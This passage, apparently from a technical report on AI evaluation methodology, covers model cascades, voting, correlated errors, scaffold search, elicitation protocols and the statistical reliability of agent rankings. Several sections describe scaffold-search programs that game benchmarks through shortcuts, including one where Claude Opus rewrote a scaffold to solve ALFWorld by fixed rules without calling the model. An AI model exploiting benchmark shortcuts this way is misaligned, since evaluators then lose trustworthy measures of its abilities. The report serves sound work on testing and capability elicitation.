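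For a router that sees only the question, a reasonable first forecast is the best single model's score plus 10% to 15% of the gap between that score and the union score. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of each model's attempt before choosing. A cascade goes further and waits for the cheap model's complete answer.

### A cascade with a threshold

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per task and solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, while a strong model costs 10 cents per task and solves 800. The strong model solves 540 of the 600 tasks that the cheap model solves and 260 of the 400 that the cheap model fails. A scorer rates its confidence in each of the cheap model's answers. The cascade accepts answers rated above a threshold and passes the other tasks to the strong model.

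At an intermediate threshold, the scorer accepts 90% of the cheap model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The cascade then keeps 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and sends the other 380 tasks to the strong model. The cheap model had solved 60 of these and failed 320. If the strong model solves each kind at its usual rate, it solves 54 + 208 = 262. The cascade therefore solves 802 tasks and costs $10 + $38 = $48, compared with 800 tasks and $100 for the strong model alone.

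| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks passed on | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 50% | 212 | 729 | $31 |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 380 | 802 | $48 |
| High | 70% | 5% | 560 | 829 | $66 |
| Strong model alone | – | – | – | 800 | $100 |

With the high threshold, the cascade solves more tasks than its stronger member. It keeps 420 right answers from the cheap model, including 42 on tasks that the strong model would have failed. It also keeps 20 wrong answers, including 13 on tasks that the strong model would have solved. The net gain is 42 − 13 = 29 tasks.

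At the middle threshold, the strong model solves only 69% of the tasks passed on to it, compared with its average of 80%, because most of them are tasks that the cheap model failed, and these are harder than average. Using the 80% average would give a forecast of 844 solved tasks instead of 802. The forecast therefore requires the strong model's results on the tasks that the cheap model fails, as well as the scorer's error rates.

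Each task that a cascade passes to the strong model incurs the cost of both models. The cascade costs less than the strong model alone only if the share of the cheap model's answers it accepts is larger than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's price, which is 10% in this example. If the cheap model cost 5 cents, the share would have to be more than half. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) observes that cascades save little when the small model is unreliable.

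Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) introduced cascades of language models in *FrugalGPT*. They reported that their system could match the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or improve on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that FrugalGPT trains a small language model to score answers, then searches for the best order of models and the best threshold at each stage. The saving on a particular benchmark can be well below 98%, as on HEADLINES, where the cascade matched GPT-4 at a fifth of its cost.

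FrugalGPT did much worse in Li and colleagues' retest. A cascade from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5 averaged 59.7, more than six points below GPT-5, at 47% of its cost. According to a new calculation from the published scores and costs, sending a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same and averaged 60.2. In the invented example, random routing on the middle cascade's budget would have solved only 684 tasks, so that cascade's scorer is well worth having. The retest used a different scorer from the original and only one basic setting, so it may not show what a well-tuned cascade could do with these two models.

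Later cascades use other signs that an answer may be wrong. In AutoMix, the model checks its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading passes a question on when several cheap models disagree. If the cheap models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Votes and shared mistakes

If three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote scores 70%. If they all give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, it scores 74.2%.

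A majority vote can even score lower than each of its members. If three models are all right on the same 55% of questions, and each is the only one right on a third of the remaining questions, each model scores 70% but the vote scores only 55%. If the models still scored 70% each but no two were ever wrong on the same question, the vote would score 100%.

Voting also works badly when the models differ in quality. If their errors are independent, one model with 90% accuracy and two with 60% reach 79% by majority vote, 11 points below the best model alone.

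Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

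Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Even so, votes from models by three leading developers are probably worth less than three independent votes.

Routing or voting among models can't produce a correct answer if every model gets the question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions, out of more than 12,000 in a harder version of MMLU, for the 37 models it examined. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, so their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that the answer was right.

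These agreement rates can't predict a vote's score on their own, because the score also depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions. But an evaluator who has saved every model's answers can count the votes without running the models again.

Shared mistakes also affect systems in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the best models from several developers as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own developer.

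### Mixing models or sampling one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a mixture in which six open models answer a question, read one another's answers and write improved ones over three layers. It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges how often a system's answers beat those of a reference model. WizardLM 8x22B, one of the six, scored 51.3% alone. The paper also reports that the mixture outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

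But the mixture produces many answers per question, so some of its gain could come from the extra attempts. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested this by combining several answers from one strong model instead. This often beat mixing different models, especially when the models differed in quality, as in the example of a 90% model outvoted by two weaker ones. The paper also identifies cases where mixing may help. A fair test of a mixture therefore compares it with its best member given the same number of attempts.

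One of the largest reported gains comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models work from text, from images or by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and pick the final guesses.

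ARC Prize tested the system on unpublished puzzles. The system scored 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, while the best of the three models alone, GPT-5.2, scored 52.9% at $1.90. This is strong evidence that the system is better than its best member run once. It is much weaker evidence about the value of mixing models, because 21 of the 29 candidates come from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini and one from Claude, and Land did not run the system with all 29 from GPT-5.2. Full runs cost about $2,400 each, which ruled out most such comparisons.

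Land's analysis of the published puzzles is more informative. Claude was the only model to solve several of them from text, which suggests that including other models helped. But changing the puzzle format also added variety. Of the 130 test grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, 15 were answered correctly by only one of the three approaches (text, images or code).

The same analysis shows how much the system lost in choosing among candidates:

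| Published puzzles | Grids solved, of 167 |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate right | 144 |
| Majority vote | 120 |
| Judges choosing among candidates | 127 |
| Judges also allowed to write a new answer | 128 |

On one grid, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer and eight gave another, but the judges picked the only correct one. On another, no candidate was right, but the judges assembled the correct answer from parts of several attempts. So the union is a ceiling only for systems that choose among existing answers. A panel of judges from all three developers did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2, which again suggests that variety doesn't always make up for a weaker member.

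Land tuned the system on these published puzzles, so the counts may be somewhat inflated. But its score on the unpublished puzzles was only about three points lower. Land also noted in February 2026 that newer single models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

Other systems decide during the search which model to ask. Sakana AI's AB-MCTS method, presented in *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), either requests a new answer or refines an earlier one at each step, depending on how well previous answers have scored. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) describes a multi-model version that also learns which model to ask, by trying each one and increasingly choosing those whose answers score well on the current task.

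Such a search can discover that a usually weak model suits a task, which a router often can't tell from the question. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes that AB-MCTS needs an external program to score complete answers. If that program gives high scores to one model's wrong answers, the search will keep returning to that model. To predict how well such a system will do, an evaluator needs each model's success rate on each task over repeated runs, and the scoring program's error rates on each model's answers.

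## Choosing which configurations to test

An evaluator who can combine 5 models, 4 scaffolds, 3 tool sets and 3 budgets has 180 configurations to choose from. Running each on 100 tasks would take 18,000 attempts, so most evaluators will test only a few.

Which few depends on the claim. A company that lets customers mix settings freely wants to know whether any mixture breaks, so it should spread its tests widely. A developer claiming that nobody can do a harmful task with its model has to look for the strongest system that someone could build. That search has six steps, in this order:

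1. List the people who might assemble the system, and the means each of them has.
2. List the models, scaffolds, tools and budgets within their reach.
3. Screen the combinations cheaply.
4. Tune the promising ones on development tasks.
5. Score the results once, on held-out tasks that played no part in the tuning.
6. Stop by a rule fixed before the search began.

### Who could assemble the system

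AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their expertise in the subject and their computing resources. An evaluator can turn these differences into a list of settings. An invented version might look like this:

| Builder | Models | Scaffolds | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | The hosted product | The developer's own | Those supplied | A monthly allowance |
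| Skilled programmer | Any model on sale | Open-source, with changes | Any public software | Thousands of dollars |
| Funded group with experts | The same, plus downloadable models it can train further | Purpose-built | Specialist software | Months of work |

A low score in the subscriber's configuration is no evidence about the funded group. If the claim covers all three builders, most of the testing should go to the third row. The evaluator can also exclude combinations that don't work, such as a 50-million-token budget in a scaffold that never condenses the conversation.

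### Covering every pair of settings

Software testers have long faced the same problem, because a program may have to run with many combinations of operating system, browser and database. One solution is a *covering array*, a list of configurations in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the example of a system with four factors, each with three settings, where ten of the 81 possible configurations are enough to cover every pair. NIST maintains an online database of these arrays.

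The 180 configurations above include 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of model and scaffold, and each configuration covers only one pair, so a covering array needs at least 20 configurations. The following covering array has exactly 20. Each cell gives the tool set (X, Y or Z) and the budget to use with that model and scaffold.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Scaffold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | X, low | Y, high | Z, medium | X, low |
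| Model B | Y, medium | Z, low | X, high | Y, medium |
| Model C | Z, high | X, medium | Y, low | Z, high |
| Model D | X, low | Y, high | Z, medium | X, low |
| Model E | Y, medium | Z, low | X, high | Y, medium |

Every model and every scaffold appears with all three tool sets and all three budgets, and every tool set appears with every budget. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 configurations. A fractional factorial design also controls how often settings appear together, so the evaluator can estimate average effects.

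Covering arrays work well for software because most faults need only a few particular settings to trigger them. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures. Some agent faults also depend on only a few settings. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, called a tool missing from Goose, and any array that covers every pairing of model and scaffold would include Qwen with Goose. But an agent fault may appear only some of the time. Qwen's appeared on 33 of 261 tasks, so an evaluator who ran the pair on ten similar tasks would have about a 74% chance of seeing it.

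A covering array is a poor way to find the strongest system. Suppose a high score requires model A, scaffold 3, tool set X and the high budget together. Each of the six pairs among these settings appears in the table, but all four never appear in the same cell. If the strongest configuration is equally likely to be any of the 180, the array has a one-in-nine chance of including it. Only six of the 20 cells use the high budget, which the strongest system most likely uses.

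### Screening for strong candidates

A larger budget usually doesn't lower a score, so an evaluator looking for the maximum score can start by fixing the budget at its highest level, which leaves 60 configurations.

The next screen can use forecasts, such as the sum of model and scaffold abilities described earlier, but it shouldn't eliminate too many candidates. On the Terminal-Bench 4 grid, keeping only the three pairings with the highest sums would have dropped the two that solved the most tasks. It is safer to keep at least a third of the candidates, plus any others that have a specific reason to do well, such as a tool that performs a step the model fails at.

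The evaluator can then use short tests to eliminate weaker configurations. Running all 60 configurations on 10 tasks, and the best 15 on another 40, takes 1,200 attempts instead of the 6,000 needed to run all 60 on 100 tasks.

Hard tasks are of little use for screening configurations. A configuration with a 10% chance of success on each task has a 35% chance of failing ten out of ten, and the evaluator would then discard it along with those that can't do the tasks at all. Easier tasks of the same kind, or credit for completing single steps, separate configurations better. These scores may rank configurations differently from the hard tasks, so it's worth also running the hard tasks on a few low scorers chosen at random.

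### Searching for scaffolds that nobody has written

A list of existing scaffolds leaves out those that an outsider might write next month. Automated scaffold search partly makes up for this. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which one model attempts a set of tasks, a second model reads the logs and edits the scaffold, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the program keeps the best-scoring version. This is expensive because testing each candidate requires complete agent runs (*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, 2026).

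The gains can be large. *Evo-Bench* (2026) had two models improve the scaffolds of three others, starting from a simple loop. (GLM-5.2 appears in both roles.)

| Model doing the tasks | Simple loop | Scaffold improved by Qwen3.7-Max | Scaffold improved by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

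DeepSeek scored 8 points below GLM when both used the simple loop, but with a better scaffold it beat GLM's simple-loop score by 5 points. A better scaffold alone could therefore disprove a claim, based on simple-loop tests, that a model can't do a task. A higher overall score can also hide a drop on some tasks, as when Qwen3.7-Max raised GLM's overall score but lowered its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

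*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes a search that gave a small model a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check against getting stuck in loops. In the paper's example, the small model then matched a large one at 8% of the cost. Testers who search only among the newest models could miss a cheap system like this.

Other results suggest that scaffold search is often a poor use of the budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with retrying the tasks, using three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowing every method five rounds. When no method could see the tasks' tests, making five separate attempts and letting the model choose its own best answer raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while scaffold search scored 67.4%.

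The team then ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a scaffold and tested that scaffold on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small gain. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of the search program that looks up scaffolds already tuned for the benchmark. This made the test of the search fairer, but a real attacker could copy the best public scaffold, so an evaluator testing an inability claim should try that scaffold too.

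Search did much better on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its own scaffold separately for each game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions as it played, compared with 43.3 when it could only retry in a fixed scaffold with the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. For Opus, about half the gain came from revising memory alone, and the rest came with tools and skills it wrote for itself.

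The list of possible builders should therefore include the agent itself. If a configuration lets a model edit its own scaffold, the evaluator should test it with that permission on and enough budget to use it.

### Gains that belong to the benchmark

A search program will exploit any pattern that raises the score, including patterns unrelated to the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. To separate these gains from others, Ding and colleagues compared the improved scaffold with the original scaffold given the same amount of computation, and with a copy of the improved scaffold that had its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. They examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a significant gain on the tasks used for the search. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The 54% is probably an underestimate, since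 the team could remove only the shortcuts it found.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold for a very small model playing the household game ALFWorld, expanding it from 66 lines of code to 503. The resulting program played the game by fixed rules and completed every task in the search set without ever calling the model, so its score is no evidence about the small model. Because an outsider might also have access to Opus, the score is some evidence about what an outsider could assemble, but only for tasks as predictable as the game.

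Held-out tasks don't always expose a shortcut. In LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics, many questions include an option stating that another option is right but that a stronger result can be proven. This option was correct every time it appeared in the search set. All three search methods found this pattern, which was also present in the held-out questions. A system using one small model got all 53 held-out questions with that option right, but only 22 of the other 71. Evaluators should read the winning scaffold's code before trusting its score, and take some of the held-out tasks from a different source.

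### Tuning first, then scoring once

Even without shortcuts, picking the best of many scores produces an overestimate. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator runs each on 50 tasks. If their results are independent, the highest score will average about 42%, but the configuration that earned it will score about 30% on new tasks.

The usual remedy is to divide the tasks into separate sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends three in its *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators: two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. *Best Practice* calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in each set is usually what matters.

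If the developer wants to claim that the system can't do something, those shares may leave too few tasks for the final test. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave about 25, and a system with a 10% chance of success on each would fail all 25 about 7% of the time. The developer should therefore also report any successes during tuning. A success on a development task still shows that the system can sometimes do that task, unless it came from a shortcut.

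*MLExpert* (2026) illustrates the whole sequence. Its search program had up to four hours and 1,000 steps to tune a scaffold on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. The scaffold could call its model at most ten times per problem. The team then froze the chosen scaffold and tested it on the held-out contests of 2023, 2024 and 2026. If a team resumes tuning after seeing the held-out score, the held-out tasks become development tasks, and the team needs new held-out tasks.

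The stopping rule should also be set before the search starts, because the people running a search often have an interest in its result. A developer that hopes to release a model may be tempted to stop while scores are low, and a company selling an agent may be tempted to continue until they are high. *HarnessFlow* (2026) fixes in advance the number of attempts to improve the scaffold. For an inability claim, the rule could also require evidence that scores have levelled off, such as ten attempts in a row that add less than two points. If the money runs out while scores are still rising, the developer should report that it hasn't found the ceiling.

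*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance, which would let outsiders check whether a team kept to its rule. A search that ends according to that rule can still miss something, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out a model's hidden capabilities long after its release.

### The UK protocol for elicitation

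AISI's protocol is a checklist for the tuning stage. Arranged in the order an experimenter would need them, its main practices are:

1. Choose a baseline to measure gains against, and decide what type of analysis to run.
2. Run a small pilot study.
3. Prevent leaks between the tuning tasks and the final ones, and allow for differences between the two sets.
4. Find and fix egregious failures.
5. Check that the agent is using its external tools properly.
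6. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason in steps, until none are left.
7. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a format that other teams can use.

The fourth step probably matters most for scaffolds, because Kapoor and colleagues often found that tasks had failed due to crashed browsers and missing files. Fixing such a fault can improve results more than any improvement in prompting. The last step also helps outsiders judge a claim that a system can't do something, because they can see from the record of failed attempts how hard the team looked. AISI wants these records mainly so that its own teams don't repeat work.

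AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power would have. It also says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, and it treats the more creative parts of its checklist as norms that are still changing. A team can therefore complete every item on the checklist and still miss a scaffold that suits the model much better than the ones it tested.

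### What official guidance and company policies ask for

In the European Union, the main text is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is one way to comply with part of the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

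Appendix 3 of the code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and lists scaffolds, tools, computing budget and further training among the means. Developers must at least match what realistic misusers could do, and must also match the scaffolds and tools that developers expect in ordinary use. They therefore have to test both a strong configuration and a typical one. The code lets them decide how many configurations to compare and when to stop looking for better ones.

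In the United States, NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is also voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on it for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can help an evaluator choose between a common scaffold and the one that customers will use, but they don't cover how much effort to put into finding the strongest one. According to NIST (2026), public comments closed on 6 October 2026 for a newer draft, AI 200-2, which covers assessments designed for a particular system.

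The international network's document has the most detailed advice on tuning, but it excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design.

Company policies have called more directly for testing the strongest configuration. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, tests should use the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the tests should also include further training. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is the right way to interpret a limited search.

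Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, called for testers to consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated, so a model could need retesting even if its weights had not changed.

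Both policies left the choice of scaffolds to the company. "Best available" could mean the best of two that a team already had or the best of 50 after a month's search. These two results would support very different claims, so readers of a test report should look for the number of configurations tried, the amount spent on each and the rule for stopping.

### Typical, vendor and strongest configurations

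A buyer who wants to know how much work a product will do should test the configuration its staff will use, with their budget and permissions. Testing the strongest known configuration would mislead this buyer if that configuration needs a specialist to run it or costs ten times as much per task. Defence testers have a similar principle, called operational realism.

The vendor's own configuration is the right one to test when checking an advertised score, and often when deciding whether to buy, since many customers never change the default. It isn't necessarily the strongest configuration, as Claude's results in Claude Code and OpenHands showed. The vendor also benefits from reporting a high score, so a buyer should rerun at least part of the test.

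Comparisons between models are harder because no single scaffold is fair to all of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring answers the same way in every case, but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to measure what each model can do. An evaluator can run every model in a common scaffold, then run each in the best scaffold found for it, using the same tuning budget for every model. If the same model wins both times, the choice of scaffold matters less. If different models win, the evaluator should report both results, because an average would not correspond to any system people can use.

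For an inability claim, the test has to include the strongest configuration that builders are known to be able to assemble, counting configurations published by outsiders. Testing the typical configuration adds almost nothing, because the claim fails if even one determined person can build something better. A developer that keeps control of the model can limit the claim to the scaffolds and tools it allows, if it can enforce those limits. Once it publishes the weights, the claim has to cover further training and every scaffold that appears later, so the developer needs a wider search and a larger margin below the danger threshold.

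## Deciding how many tasks, scaffolds and repeats are needed

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more tasks, more scaffolds or more repeats. The best split depends on the claim being tested, because a difference that matters for one claim can be a source of error for another. Suppose model A beats model B in a particular scaffold only because that scaffold suits A. A buyer who plans to use the scaffold should count this as a real advantage, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which model is stronger in general.

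*Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests of people, quantifies this distinction. It splits the variation in scores into parts that come from models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions. The *signal* is the variation that a claim is about, and *noise* is variation that could change the result for other reasons. *Reliability* is the signal divided by signal plus noise, so it lies between 0 and 1.

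### The formula for ranking models

For a claim about which models are stronger across scaffolds, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives this formula for a test with *T* tasks and *S* scaffolds:

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*T* + σ²ₘₛ/*S* + σ²ᵣ/(*T* × *S*)).

Each σ² is a variance on the log-odds scale. The signal is σ²ₘ, the variance between models. The noise consists of σ²ₘₜ, which measures how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task, σ²ₘₛ, which measures how much it varies from scaffold to scaffold, and σ²ᵣ, which covers all other variation, including chance. The formula leaves out the average difficulty of the tasks and the average effect of each scaffold because they don't affect the ranking as long as every model is tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

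Take a model variance of 1, a model-by-task variance of 1, a model-by-scaffold variance of 0.5 and a residual of 3.29, the standard value for pass-or-fail results on this scale. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the noise is 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100 = 0.30, so the reliability is 1/1.30, or 0.77. Other ways of spending about 100 runs per model give different results:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
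|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 17 | 102 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |

Six scaffolds with 17 tasks do better than two scaffolds with any number of tasks. For a fixed number of runs, the best ratio of tasks to scaffolds equals the ratio of the model-by-task variance to the model-by-scaffold variance, which is two to one here. Installing and debugging a new scaffold also takes time, so the most efficient design will usually have fewer scaffolds than this rule suggests.

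If the models' strengths follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.77 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 84% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.85 does so about 87% of the time.

For a claim about complete systems, the scaffold's effects count as signal. Suppose the variance of the scaffolds' averages is 0.5, and the variance from different tasks favouring different scaffolds is 1. The signal variance is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the noise variance over 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.11. The reliability is 0.95 for ranking complete systems, compared with 0.77 for ranking the underlying models from the same runs.

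### How reliable current agent rankings are

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies this method to 22 benchmarks. The main results come from the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. On these nine, the reliability of rankings of complete systems ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, and that of rankings of models from 0.148 to 0.841. Five of the nine show the pattern:

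| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 on any of these benchmarks, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. On most of them, an evaluator who wants to know which model is stronger should therefore add scaffolds before tasks.

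The individual figures are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The paper also estimates how similarly the same models rank under two different scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable model ranking, even though switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points. The leaderboard covers 34 models on this benchmark, from very weak to very strong, and a change of scaffold rarely reverses the order of two models that are far apart. Reliability therefore depends on both the benchmark and the set of models being compared. In the invented example, if the models were half as spread out, the model variance would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the design with six scaffolds and 17 tasks would have a reliability of 0.59 instead of 0.85.

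In the paper, scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, because a hard set of tasks or a poor scaffold lowers all the scores without changing their order. A claim that a system is below a danger threshold depends on the score of its strongest configuration, whereas the formula for models averages over scaffolds.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

If the claim concerns agent tasks in general, differences between benchmarks add further noise. The paper projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

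Adding scaffolds should help here too. In a new calculation from the paper's average estimates, running each model on 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks in one scaffold (126 runs per model) gives a reliability of 0.73. Running it on five tasks from each benchmark in three scaffolds (135 runs) gives 0.83. The size of this gain is uncertain because 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the data contain little evidence about how models and scaffolds combine across benchmarks.

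The paper compared two rankings of the models with their results on four other benchmarks. The ranking adjusted for tasks and scaffolds had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with those results, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by average score. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the difference was not large enough on any single benchmark to rule out chance.

### Repeats or new tasks

The leaderboard rarely repeats a run, so its data can't show how much repeats would help. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed.

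Repeats add little information about other tasks when results look like this. Suppose a system always fails 60% of tasks, always solves 30%, and solves the other 10% half the time, for a true average of 35%. An evaluator who draws tasks at random would make these typical errors in estimating the average:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.7 points |
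| 50 | 10 | 500 | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |

The repeats are much more useful if the evaluator cares only about those 50 tasks, for instance because they are the jobs a company wants done. The only error then comes from random variation between runs, and running each task ten times reduces it from 2.2 points to 0.7. Repeats matter most when the claim is about a single harmful task.

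A small pilot can show whether results vary more between repeats, tasks or scaffolds. For example, an evaluator could run 20 tasks three times each in each of three scaffolds. Another option, which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends, is to add runs until the interval around the score narrows to a width chosen beforehand. If all the added runs are repeats, though, the interval applies only to the tasks already in the test.

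### Correcting the best of many scores

The best of many scores is usually too high. In the earlier example, 20 configurations with a true success rate of 30% had a top score of about 42% on 50 tasks. The error grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of tasks. On 50 tasks, the best score would average about 37.5% with five configurations and about 46% with 100. With 20 configurations and 500 tasks, it would average about 34%.

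If no new tasks are available for retesting the winner, an evaluator can correct its score by moving it towards the average of all the configurations, with a larger correction when reliability is lower. In the example, luck gives each score on 50 tasks a variance of about 42 square points. If the configurations' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance would be 25, and the reliability would be 25/(25 + 42) = 0.37. A configuration that scored 42% when the average was 30% would then have an estimated true rate of 30 + 0.37 × 12, or about 34.5%.

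HiBayES, a method developed at AISI, makes this kind of correction automatically. It uses a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which estimates the success rates of tasks, subjects and models together and assumes that members of a group resemble one another. Each estimate moves towards its group's average, and moves further when there is less data. Statisticians call this approach *partial pooling* and the movement towards the average *shrinkage*. On GAIA's all-or-nothing results, a version that gave each task its own success rate fitted better than a simpler version that gave similar tasks the same rate.

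HiBayES also stops the largest set of questions from dominating an overall score. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, where it scored about 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored about 84%. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES gives an overall score of roughly 66%, halfway between the two.

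Another advantage is that evaluators get a range of plausible success rates, from which they can calculate the chance that the true rate is above a threshold. If a system solves 20 of 100 independent tasks, and all success rates seemed equally likely before testing, there is about a 14% chance that its true rate is above 25%. This is more informative than reporting only that 20% is below the threshold.

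Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead evaluators, because a model tested on only ten tasks will have a very wide interval, which could contain the interval of a clearly better or worse model. To show that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and check that the whole interval for the difference between the systems falls within that limit in both directions.

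Shrinkage can also lead to a false inability claim, since it lowers the estimate for a configuration that really is exceptional. The evaluator should retest any outlier before accepting the lower figure. Partial pooling also doesn't correct for selective reporting, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes. If a developer publishes only its best result, nobody else knows what average to shrink it towards.

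### When every attempt fails

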